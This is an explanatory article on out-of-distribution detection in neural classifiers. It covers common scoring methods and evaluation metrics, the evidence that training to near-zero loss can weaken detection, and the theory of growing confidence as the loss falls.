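# Why driving training loss to zero can weaken out-of-distribution detection: flooding and related changes to the training loss

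## Training loss, unfamiliar inputs and how detection is measured

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the ten types of animals and vehicles in the CIFAR-10 dataset. Given a photograph of a house number, a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 will still return a label such as "truck" or "bird", sometimes with near-total confidence. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that such an input belongs to none of the classes, so that software can set it aside or pass it to a person. Many detectors compute a score from a network that has already been trained to classify, usually until its training loss is close to zero. Some researchers have found that the same network separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs better at an earlier point in training. Flooding, a method that holds the training loss above a chosen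 level, is one way to act on that finding.

### From an input to a loss

The network passes an input $x$ through many layers. The activations of the layer just before the last are its features, $h(x)$; ResNet-18, a common mid-sized design, has 512 of them. The last layer then takes a different weighted sum of the features for each class. These sums are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_C$ for $C$ classes, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

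$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier with the classes cat, dog and truck produces the logits 3, 1 and 0 for a photograph of a cat. Softmax gives the cat a probability of about 0.84, the dog 0.11 and the truck 0.04.

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class $y$:

$$\ell = -\log p_y = \log \sum_{j} e^{z_j} - z_y$$

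The training loss is the average of this quantity over the training examples. The training error is a cruder measure, the share of training examples for which the largest logit belongs to the wrong class. *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2020) writes both as averages over the same data. The loss averages the cross-entropy, and the error averages a value that is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

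A correct answer with probability 0.6 has a cross-entropy loss of 0.51, and one with probability 0.99 has a loss of 0.01, yet both count as zero error. In the cat example, doubling the logits to 6, 2 and 0 changes no prediction, but it raises the cat's probability to 0.98 and lowers the loss from 0.17 to 0.02. The loss reaches zero only at a probability of exactly 1, which no finite logits can produce, so it can always fall further.

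Large networks reach zero training error because they can memorise their training data. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by replacing the labels of CIFAR-10 with random ones, which left no pattern to learn. A network with about 1.6 million weights still matched the labels of all 50,000 training images, but scored 9.78% on the test images, roughly chance for ten classes. They also proved that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ weights can reproduce any labelling of $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that these networks had almost no training error on the random labels, whereas a simple class of models would have had high error.

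*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that once a network classifies nearly every training example correctly, the remaining way to lower the loss is to raise its confidence. The paper also reports that, for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, the test loss rose over a stretch of training in which the test error fell from 29% to 27%. An engineer who cares mainly about accuracy therefore has a decent reason to keep training.

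### Near and far

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same source as the training data and belongs to one of the classes. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input, as the term is used here, belongs to none of them. How hard it is to detect depends heavily on what it looks like, so *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, divides its test sets into near-OOD and far-OOD. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet and show specific objects, such as bottles and apples, much as the training images do. The far-OOD images are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

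The line is less clear for ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are so varied that resemblance is hard to define. The benchmark's designers sorted its test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them, so "near" partly means "hard to detect". *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) adds two groups for ImageNet classifiers: "extreme" inputs such as handwritten digits, and synthetic images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor.

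### Scoring an input and grading the score

A detector computes a score $S(x)$ and accepts the input as familiar if $S(x)$ is at or above a threshold. Engineers usually set the threshold from ID data alone, since they do not know in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will be. The oldest score in common use is the maximum softmax probability, the network's confidence in its top class:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \, p_c(x)$$

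Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* after finding that OOD inputs tend to get a lower top probability than correctly classified ID inputs. It is a post-hoc detector, meaning it works on a trained network without retraining.

Two measures grade almost every detector. Take twenty ID inputs with these scores:

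0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.87, 0.85, 0.83, 0.81, 0.78, 0.74, 0.69, 0.62, 0.45

and ten OOD inputs, shown here with the number of ID scores that beat each one:

| OOD score | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID scores above it | 10 | 15 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

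AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. The twenty ID inputs and ten OOD inputs form 200 pairs, and the ID input scores higher in 177 of them, so the AUROC is 88.5%. Guessing would give 50%. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. Here, accepting nineteen of the twenty ID inputs puts the threshold at 0.62. Four of the ten OOD inputs score at least that much, so the FPR95 is 40% (lower is better).

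FPR95 depends on the few ID inputs that look least familiar. If the score of 0.62 dropped to 0.52, the threshold would have to drop too, and FPR95 would rise to 60%. AUROC would fall only to 87.5%.

Both measures depend only on the order of the inputs, so squaring all thirty scores would change neither result. High confidence on unfamiliar inputs therefore hurts detection only when those inputs score higher than familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%, but the AUROC was still 90% because real digits mostly scored even higher.

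Even when every logit grows by the same factor, though, one input can overtake another in confidence. For example, an input with logits 2, 0 and 0 has a top probability of 0.79, while one with logits 1.5, 0 and −10 has a top probability of 0.82. Doubling all the logits raises these probabilities to 0.96 and 0.95, which reverses their order.

Published FPR95 figures depend on which class the benchmark counts as positive. The original *OpenOOD* (2022) benchmark counted ID inputs as positive, as in the calculation above, while version 1.5 counts OOD inputs as positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that AUROC is the same either way, provided the sign of the score is flipped too. FPR95 does change, because with OOD as the positive class it becomes the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly rejects while catching 95% of the OOD inputs. In the example, the detector has to catch all ten OOD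 inputs to reach 95%, and it then rejects half the ID inputs, so FPR95 is 50% instead of 40%.

### Scores from logits and scores from features

The maximum logit skips the softmax step:

$$S_{\text{logit}}(x) = \max_c \, z_c(x)$$

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, argued for it because large datasets contain many classes that look alike. A network may split its probability among several of them, giving an ordinary ID image a low top probability. Their results fit this explanation, since switching scores raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8% for a network trained on Places365, a set of 365 kinds of scene, but only from 90.08% to 90.22% on CIFAR-10.

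The energy score uses all the logits at once, through the log-sum-exp function:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{c} e^{z_c(x)}$$

With the sign used here, a higher score means a more familiar input, as for every other score. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define energy as *minus* this sum, so high energy means an unfamiliar input, and then apply their threshold to the negative energy. Other papers differ in which of the two they call "energy".

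These three scores are related because the logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. In the cat example, $\log 0.84 = 3 - 3.17$. Softmax confidence therefore depends only on the gap between the maximum logit and the energy score, not on their overall level. In an example from Liu and colleagues where the level is informative, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number got softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. Cross-entropy does not directly determine that level, since adding the same constant to every logit raises the energy score by that constant and leaves the loss unchanged.

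On average, the energy score cut FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0% for the CIFAR-10 network. With house numbers as the OOD set, FPR95 improved from 48.5% to 35.6%, but AUROC worsened slightly, from 91.9% to 91.0%. The two measures can rank detectors differently, so a claim that a change to training "improves detection" needs to specify the measure.

Another family of scores ignores the logits and asks how far the input's features lie from those of the training data. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the features spread around their class averages. The score is minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average:

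$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \max_c \, -\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance matrix gives more weight to differences in directions where the training features vary little. On a CIFAR-10 network with images of house numbers as OOD inputs, the Mahalanobis distance alone reached an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 89.9% for softmax confidence. Adding small input perturbations and features from earlier layers raised the AUROC to 99.1%, so "Mahalanobis" results from different papers may refer to rather different detectors.

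The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a roughly Gaussian cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that assumption, found that the features failed it, and dropped it. They rescale every feature vector to length one, $u(x) = h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$, and measure the distance to the $k$-th closest training example, $u_{(k)}$:

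$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\,\lVert u(x) - u_{(k)} \rVert$$

With $k = 50$ on CIFAR-10, the average FPR95 was 29.2%, compared with 37.9% for Mahalanobis distance and 57.7% for softmax confidence on the same network.

None of these scores can recover a distinction that the network never learned. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on only airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance, because a network can tell cats from trucks without encoding what separates a cat from a dog. They conclude that using such a classifier for OOD detection is misconceived, because it can show that an input is ambiguous or has odd features, but neither is the same as being OOD. That seems too strong as a judgment of the scores' usefulness, given how well they detect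 far-OOD inputs, but the problem seriously limits near-OOD detection.

### What detection leaves out

Detecting an unfamiliar input is a different task from classifying a distorted one correctly. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution (ID) in their benchmark, so a model should still label it "dog". *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also distinguishes detection from generalisation, where the aim is to predict correctly on new data. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) does not accept this distinction as a guide to practice. It argues that some distortions leave no sensible answer to the classification task, and that a detector should then reject the input even though it belongs to a known class.

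Classification errors also complicate the measurement of OOD detection, because softmax confidence partly reflects how hard an input is to classify. Krumpl and colleagues found that it separated OOD inputs from correctly classified ID inputs with an AUROC of 90.7%, averaged over 56 networks, but from misclassified ID inputs with only 67.7%.

Calibration is a separate property from OOD detection performance. A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so about 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Squaring every confidence would make a calibrated classifier miscalibrated without changing its AUROC. A classifier could also be perfectly calibrated on ID inputs and still give every house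 number a confidence of 0.99, because the calibration test contains no house numbers.

Good calibration may come with good detection, but detection still needs to be measured directly. In *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026), a penalty that improved calibration on ID data did not help detection. The training method in *Calibration in One Go* (2026) improved calibration and also performed well at detection, though results varied between datasets.

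In *Unleashing Mask*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023) asked whether a well-trained classifier is the best starting point for a detector. The last stretch of training may mostly raise the network's confidence on examples it already gets right. That could make it better or worse at ranking familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones. If the ranking gets worse, a further question is whether keeping the loss above zero would prevent that.

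## How detection changes during a single training run

Zhu and colleagues trained DenseNet-101, an image classifier with 101 layers, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, or passes through all 50,000 training images. During training, they used the energy score to separate familiar images from three sets of OOD images. Detection and classification both improved early on, and by about epoch 60 the training loss was small and FPR95 had reached a good level. Over the last 40 epochs, the training loss kept falling towards zero while FPR95 got worse.

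After epoch 60, the network became more confident on both familiar and unfamiliar images. The energy scores for the two groups overlapped more at epoch 100 than at epoch 60, which made the groups harder to separate with a threshold.

The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, could have caused this. In the main run it fell from 0.1 along a cosine curve. Zhu and colleagues also tried a piecewise linear decline, a drop of 0.01 every ten epochs, and a cut to a tenth of the current rate every 30 epochs. On CIFAR-100, with wildlife photographs from iNaturalist as OOD images, all four schedules produced a middle stage with better FPR95 and AUROC than the final network. The same pattern appeared with a second architecture, the wide residual network WRN-40-4, on both CIFAR-10 (with house numbers and textures as OOD images) and CIFAR-100 (with iNaturalist and two collections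 of scenes). All of these OOD images are far-OOD, so the repeats don't show whether near-OOD detection changes in the same way.

### Why this is not ordinary overfitting

A network overfits, in the usual sense, when its training error keeps falling while its test error rises. Zhu and colleagues found that test accuracy was still improving after epoch 60, so their network was not overfitting in this sense. Its test loss was also still falling, unlike that of the 110-layer network studied by Guo and colleagues.

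Engineers often guard against overfitting by keeping the checkpoint with the best accuracy on held-out data. If accuracy is best near the end of training, they will not select epoch 60. Zhu and colleagues compared this form of early stopping with two other standard remedies, stronger weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero) and dropout (which switches off random activations during training). The FPR95 figures for CIFAR-10 with the energy score were as follows (lower is better).

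| Training | DenseNet-101 | WRN-40-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38.3% | 58.5% |
| Early stopping on accuracy | 37.8% | 67.6% |
| Weight decay of 0.01 | 47.6% | 50.2% |
| Dropout rate of 0.3 | 51.2% | 52.2% |

With DenseNet-101, early stopping on accuracy made almost no difference to detection, while weight decay and dropout made it worse. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the usual remedies have limited benefits for detection. This fits the DenseNet-101 results but is less accurate for WRN-40-4, where weight decay and dropout recovered some of the lost detection, lowering FPR95 by about 8 and 6 points respectively.

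These results compare checkpoints of one network, so they don't show that less accurate classifiers are better detectors in general. Among separately trained networks, Zhu and colleagues found that DenseNet-101 was slightly more accurate than WRN-40-4 and much better at detection. Krumpl and colleagues found that detection in ImageNet classifiers improved with accuracy up to a point and then declined.

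### How much is luck in choosing a checkpoint

Zhu and colleagues write that there "always exists" an earlier stage with better detection than the final one. This is partly true by construction, because the best of many checkpoints, chosen by its result on the OOD test data, will score at least as well as the last one. Suppose twenty checkpoints all have the same underlying AUROC, and each measured value varies independently around it with a standard deviation of one point. The best measured value will then exceed the last by 1.9 points on average.

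Detection varies a lot between checkpoints. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Average of Pruning*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and tracked its AUROC for detecting scenes from the LSUN dataset. Late in training, the test error barely moved, but AUROC changed sharply between neighbouring checkpoints. Other detection scores, including the energy score, were also unstable. Small random changes to the final weights also changed AUROC sharply, which suggests that training had reached weights where detection is fragile even though classification is not.

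*Average of Pruning* also reports that the final FPR95 of the energy score was 35.2%, plus or minus 3.4 points, over five training runs. Detection can also vary between checkpoints of a generative model. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022) compares checkpoints of Glow, which assigns a likelihood to each image. Two checkpoints from the same training run could have almost the same likelihood on CIFAR-10 test images but differ considerably in how well they detected house numbers.

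Luck does not seem to explain the whole decline, though. Before the erratic stage, Cheng and colleagues found a stage when training error was near zero and test error was still falling, but AUROC was already going down. They then replaced the network's weights with a running average across successive epochs, which should remove most of the chance variation. This smoothed out the jumps, but the decline remained. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between the best checkpoint and the last one. It also comes from a different architecture, a training schedule twice as long and a separate research group.

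Researchers can avoid the selection problem by using one OOD dataset to choose the checkpoint and another to evaluate it. They can also decide which checkpoints to compare before measuring any of them, as one study of text classifiers did.

### Text classifiers

In *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022) took three language models already trained on large amounts of general text (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) and fine-tuned each one, or trained it further, to classify film reviews by sentiment, newsgroup posts by topic or questions by type. The OOD inputs were texts from other datasets, so a classifier of film reviews might have to flag newsgroup posts or image captions. The researchers saved checkpoints at fixed points between 1,000 and 20,000 training steps and repeated the procedure with three random seeds.

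The classifiers had converged by 3,000 steps, and their validation loss had not risen by 20,000. Detection still got worse with longer fine-tuning for every combination of model and score except the Mahalanobis score on RoBERTa. FPR95 worsened more than AUROC. Colombo and colleagues tested softmax confidence, the energy score, the Mahalanobis score and a feature-based score of their own, so the decline was not limited to scores computed from logits. They recommend stopping early.

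Colombo and colleagues fixed the checkpoints in advance, and the trend held across models and seeds, so a lucky checkpoint is unlikely to explain it. However, the cause may differ from the one in image classifiers. A pretrained language model starts with features that distinguish many kinds of text, and fine-tuning on film reviews may overwrite those that the task does not need. DenseNet-101 started from random weights and had no such features to lose. Colombo and colleagues also tracked detection against the number of training steps, not the training loss, so their result supports shorter fine-tuning more directly than it supports a higher loss. All three models are also small by current standards.

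### Do atypical examples cause the decline?

Zhu and colleagues attribute the decline to atypical examples, the training images that look unlike most of their class. Neural networks tend to learn typical examples first. Zhu and colleagues found that many of the images DenseNet-101 still misclassified at epoch 60 had unusual content and lay close to the boundary between classes. To label an odd-looking bird correctly, the network has to connect "bird" with features that most birds lack. Some OOD images may also have those features and would then get a higher score. In a two-dimensional projection, the learned features looked more spread out at epoch 100 than at epoch 60, but such projections distort distances and are weak evidence by themselves.

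This explanation would account for accuracy and detection moving in opposite directions, because atypical examples are useful for classification. Researchers measure how far a network has to memorise a training example $x_i$ with label $y_i$ by comparing networks trained with and without it:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[f(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ in the training set}] - \Pr[f(x_i) = y_i \mid i \text{ left out}]$$

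A score near 1 means that networks get the example right only if they trained on it. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 40% of the CIFAR-100 training images score above 0.15. Networks that memorise such images do better on similar rare images in the test set, so the last stretch of training can raise accuracy regardless of its effect on detection.

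To test their explanation, Zhu and colleagues ran the training images through the epoch-60 DenseNet-101 and used each image's loss to select an atypical set and a typical set. For CIFAR-10, with 200 images in each set, the network correctly classified 3.5% of the atypical images and all of the typical ones. They then fine-tuned the epoch-60 network on each set separately and measured detection again. They repeated this with larger sets, with WRN-40-4 and with CIFAR-100.

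The table gives the resulting AUROC for sets of 200 images from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 from CIFAR-100. The last column, added for comparison from elsewhere in the same paper, gives the average AUROC of the energy score for a network that completed all 100 epochs.

| Training data | Network | Fine-tuned on atypical | Fine-tuned on typical | Normal training to epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet-101 | 81.45% | 82.86% | 92.07% |
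| CIFAR-10 | WRN-40-4 | 85.13% | 86.26% | 87.69% |
| CIFAR-100 | DenseNet-101 | 71.96% | 74.79% | 76.29% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-40-4 | 66.64% | 71.95% | 74.00% |

The network fine-tuned on typical images had the better FPR95 in all twelve such comparisons that Zhu and colleagues report. It also had the better AUROC in eleven and tied in the other, with an average lead of 2.3 points. The comparisons are not independent, since the larger sets probably contain many of the same images as the smaller ones, but a pattern this regular is unlikely to be noise.

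It is much less clear that the pattern supports the explanation. Zhu and colleagues give no result for the epoch-60 network before fine-tuning, so the experiment cannot show whether typical images improved detection, left it unchanged or damaged it less than other images did. The last column of the table suggests damage. The comparison is rough because they do not name the score or the OOD images behind the fine-tuning results, but this hardly matters for DenseNet-101 on CIFAR-10. After normal training, its AUROC was at least 87.5% on each of seven OOD datasets, with either softmax confidence or the energy score, whereas no fine-tuned version got above 85.9%. Fine-tuning on a few hundred of the 50,000 images thus seems to hurt detection more than the last 40 epochs of normal training did, whichever images are used.

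The two sets also differ in how strongly they change the network. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the correct logit is $p_y - 1$. This is −0.01 for a typical image with a probability of 0.99 on the correct class and −0.95 for an atypical image with a probability of 0.05, which is 95 times as large in magnitude. The network fine-tuned on typical images may therefore have remained better at detection simply because its weights changed less.

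Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) make a related argument in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, a paper on removing the influence of particular examples from a trained model. They point out that if a network does not need to memorise an example, its predictions on that example will be much the same whether or not the example was in the training set. They also found that such examples were easier to unlearn with most methods. By the same reasoning, a few more passes over typical images should change little. A fairer experiment would match the two fine-tuned networks for how far their weights had moved. A better one would leave out the atypical images from the start and test whether the late decline disappeared.

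Xu and colleagues trained networks with and without atypical images, though they measured classification, not detection. They kept all the typical CIFAR-100 images and added none, a fifth or all of the atypical ones. In adversarial training, where the network learns from images altered to fool it, the atypical images lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on typical test images from 92% to 85% and made the features of different classes more alike. Neither effect appeared in ordinary training.

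This is a problem for the idea that atypical examples blur a network's features in general, but it does not refute Zhu and colleagues' explanation. Different classes can stay well apart while OOD images move closer to all of them. Xu and colleagues used no OOD images, so their experiment could not detect that.

### Redundant features as another explanation

Cheng and colleagues explain the decline they found differently. They argue that a large network which trains on after reaching near-zero error picks up many weak features that help it tell the classes apart but are just as common in OOD images. They illustrate this with a simple model with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input has one special feature, $x_1$, which averages $y$ for ID inputs and 0 for OOD inputs. It also has $d$ common features, which average $\eta y$ for ID inputs, where $\eta$ is small. For OOD inputs the common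 features average $+\eta$ or $-\eta$ at random, so they look the same as in ID inputs. All the features have Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best classifier takes the sign of

$$f(x) = x_1 + \eta \sum_{i=2}^{d+1} x_i$$

and the size of $f(x)$ serves as the detection score.

Each common feature carries some information about $y$, so it helps classification a little. For detection, it adds noise and raises the scores of ID and OOD inputs equally, and only $x_1$ distinguishes the two. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, going from 10,000 to 50,000 common features cuts the classification error from 7.9% to 0.7%. Cheng and colleagues show that the share of OOD inputs scoring above a fixed threshold rises steeply as common features are added. Part of that rise occurs because all scores go up while the threshold stays fixed, but the ranking also gets worse, with AUROC falling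 from 66.6% to 61.3% in the same model.

The model does not include training time, so it applies to the decline within a run only if late training mostly adds common features. Cheng and colleagues provide indirect evidence for this. When they made a wide residual network wider, its accuracy kept rising while AUROC rose and then fell. They also tried pruning, which permanently sets the smallest weights to zero. They removed 20% of the remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, trained again, and repeated this nine times. The decline during training weakened as they removed more weights. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with softmax confidence, pruning lowered the final FPR95 from 50.0% to 46.2% and raised AUROC from 91.6% to 92.9%.

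Pruning is an intervention on the network, and it made the decline smaller, which is more than the fine-tuning experiment of Zhu and colleagues achieved. But this result does not decide between the two explanations, because a network with a tenth of its weights also has less capacity to memorise atypical images. The explanations may even describe the same process, if the redundant features are the ones the network learns to fit those images.

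### Outlier detection without class labels

A similar decline can occur in unsupervised outlier detection, where the training data has no labels and contains some of the outliers the model is supposed to find. A common approach uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses each input and then tries to reconstruct it. Inputs with a large reconstruction error count as outliers. The training loss is the average reconstruction error, so training lowers the same error that should stay high for outliers.

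Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *GradStop* why this works for a while. The normal examples are numerous and similar, so their gradients (the changes to the weights that would lower each example's loss) mostly point in the same direction. Each outlier has a larger gradient, but the outliers are few and their gradients point in different directions, so they partly cancel. The autoencoder therefore learns to reconstruct normal examples first. If training continues, it learns the outliers too, and the difference in error shrinks. On the *shuttle* dataset, AUROC fluctuated and declined while the loss kept improving. The decline disappeared when Zhang and colleagues removed the outliers from the training data.

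The atypical-example explanation still needs that kind of control. An autoencoder that learns to reconstruct outliers makes those same outliers look familiar. Zhu and colleagues' explanation requires that learning odd images from the training classes also makes other images, which the network has never seen, look familiar, and the *shuttle* result does not test this.

The decline does not always happen. On another dataset, *vowels*, the autoencoder kept improving throughout training, while a different method, DeepSVDD, got worse from the start. No fixed number of epochs would have suited both. The paper's stopping rule, GradStop, needs no labels. During training, it treats the examples with the largest gradients as likely outliers and those with the smallest as likely normal examples. It then compares the gradients within and between the two groups, and stops training when the comparison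 suggests that the model no longer favours normal examples. In tests with four detection methods on 47 datasets, GradStop reduced the loss of performance and significantly improved the autoencoder.

An engineer training a classifier faces the same difficulty, since finding out that epoch 60 was the best place to stop requires OOD data. Monin (2026), in *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, looked for warning signs of a different kind of failure in the training process. He trained small networks to sort handwritten digits into two groups, with a coloured pixel in the corner that revealed the correct group, then tested them on digits without the pixel. These digits still belong to the known groups, so the experiment measures accuracy under changed conditions, not OOD detection.

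In many runs, accuracy without the pixel kept pace at first and then fell behind permanently. Monin trained a simple predictor to estimate whether a lasting gap would open within the next 200 training steps. Its inputs were nine quantities, including the loss, the average confidence and the size of the gradients, each summarised over the previous 100 steps. On new runs of the same network, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The number of training steps alone did not help predict the gap. When Monin applied the predictor to a different architecture without retraining it, its accuracy dropped to 58%, although a version that used only confidence and entropy (how evenly the network spreads its probability over the classes) transferred better.

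## What theory says about confidence as the loss approaches zero

Late in training, a network may learn atypical examples or redundant features. A simpler possibility is that it mostly becomes more confident about everything. The mathematics of this increase in confidence is well understood, but by itself it proves little about out-of-distribution detection.

### Why the loss never reaches zero

With two classes, the loss on an example depends only on its margin $m$, which is the correct logit minus the other one. The softmax formula then simplifies to

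$$p_y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}, \qquad \ell = \log(1+e^{-m})$$

The loss is positive for any finite margin because $e^{-m}$ is positive. For large margins the loss is close to $e^{-m}$, so a margin of 4.6 gives a loss of 0.01 and a margin of 9.2 gives 0.0001. Each tenfold reduction in the loss adds 2.3 to the margin. With ten classes, and all nine wrong logits equally far below the correct one, a loss of 0.01 requires a margin of 6.8.

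A network can raise its margins without learning anything new about the images, for instance by doubling its logits, as in the cat example. If training multiplies the last layer's weights and biases by some $\alpha > 1$, every margin $m$ becomes $\alpha m$. No decision changes, but the loss falls on examples with a positive margin and rises on examples with a negative one.

Mistakes on the training data therefore limit how far raising confidence can lower the loss. Suppose a two-class network classifies 99 of 100 training examples correctly, each with a margin of 3, and gets the last one wrong with a margin of −3. The average loss is lowest at $\alpha = 1.53$, where every prediction has a confidence of 0.99, matching the network's 99% accuracy. If the network then classifies the last example correctly too, there is no best $\alpha$, because any increase lowers the loss. Weight decay restores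 a finite best value. Logit normalisation, a change to the loss that fixes the length of the logit vector during training, prevents this growth directly.

### How fast the weights grow

Gradient descent trains a model by repeatedly moving its weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) analysed its effect on a linear classifier, which predicts a class from the sign of $w^\top x$, a weighted sum of the inputs. They proved that if some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly, the training loss goes to zero while the length of the weight vector $w$ goes to infinity.

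A small step in the direction of $w_*$ from any starting point increases every margin and so lowers every example's loss. The slope of the loss is therefore never zero at finite weights. Gradient descent with small enough steps always drives the slope towards zero, so the weights must grow without limit.

This growth is slow, because the slope shrinks along with the loss. Take a single weight $w$ with loss $e^{-w}$. Starting from zero and taking very small steps, the weight after training time $t$ is $\log(1+t)$ and the loss is $1/(1+t)$. Going from $t = 1{,}000$ to $t = 1{,}000{,}000$ cuts the loss a thousandfold but only doubles the weight. The general result has the same form:

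$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t)$$

Here $\hat{w}$ points in the direction that maximizes the smallest training margin for weights of a given length. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets.

Soudry and colleagues proved a similar result for cross-entropy with many classes. They also extended the two-class result to deep networks, but only when a single layer is training and the same units stay active for each training example. Ordinary training does not meet those conditions, so they also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without weight decay and recorded what happened:

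| Epoch | 50 | 400 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the last layer's weights | 13.6 | 20.3 | 27.5 |
| Training loss | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.00003 |
| Training error | 4% | 0.07% | 0% |
| Validation loss | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.18 |
| Validation error | 12.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |

Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the norm of the last layer's weights doubled and the training loss fell by a factor of more than 3,000. The validation loss more than doubled, even though the network made fewer mistakes. This can happen because doubling all the logits raises the loss on a misclassified example with a margin of −5 from about 5 to about 10. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise engineers to use the validation error, not the validation loss, to decide when to stop training. Their advice concerns classification, and they did not test detection.

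The falling validation error also means that late training did more than multiply the logits by a constant, which would have left every decision unchanged. Unlike this network, the one whose detection declined in Zhu and colleagues' main experiment was also trained with weight decay, so its weights would not have grown without limit.

### Confidence far from the training data

Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for almost any input $x$ to such a network, the confidence in some class tends to 1 as $x$ is multiplied by an ever larger number $\alpha$, which moves it far from the training data.

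The argument relies on the fact that a ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, $Vx + a$. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never come back to it. As $\alpha$ grows, $\alpha x$ must therefore end up in one region and stay there. From then on, the gap between the logits of classes $k$ and $l$ is

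$$\alpha\,(v_k - v_l)^\top x + a_k - a_l$$

where $v_k$ and $v_l$ are rows of $V$. The gap grows in proportion to $\alpha$ as long as no two rows are identical, which is a very mild condition. The class with the largest $v_k^\top x$ eventually takes nearly all the probability.

Hein and colleagues tested this by scaling up the pixel values of random noise images until the network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. Pixel values have a maximum, so these scaled inputs are no longer valid images, and the theorem does not directly apply to images. But when the researchers forced the pixels back into the valid range, the network was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the noise images for every dataset.

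Not every architecture behaves this way. Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function networks, which compare an input with stored examples, assign nearly equal probability to every class far from the data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) shows that confidence can approach 1 only if the gap between the top logit and the others grows without limit. Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations separately for each input, prevents this by keeping the logits bounded, but batch normalisation, which uses statistics from the training data and is common in image classifiers, does not. Rashid and colleagues propose adding an "unfamiliar" class whose logit depends on the squares of the features, so that it outgrows the others far from the data.

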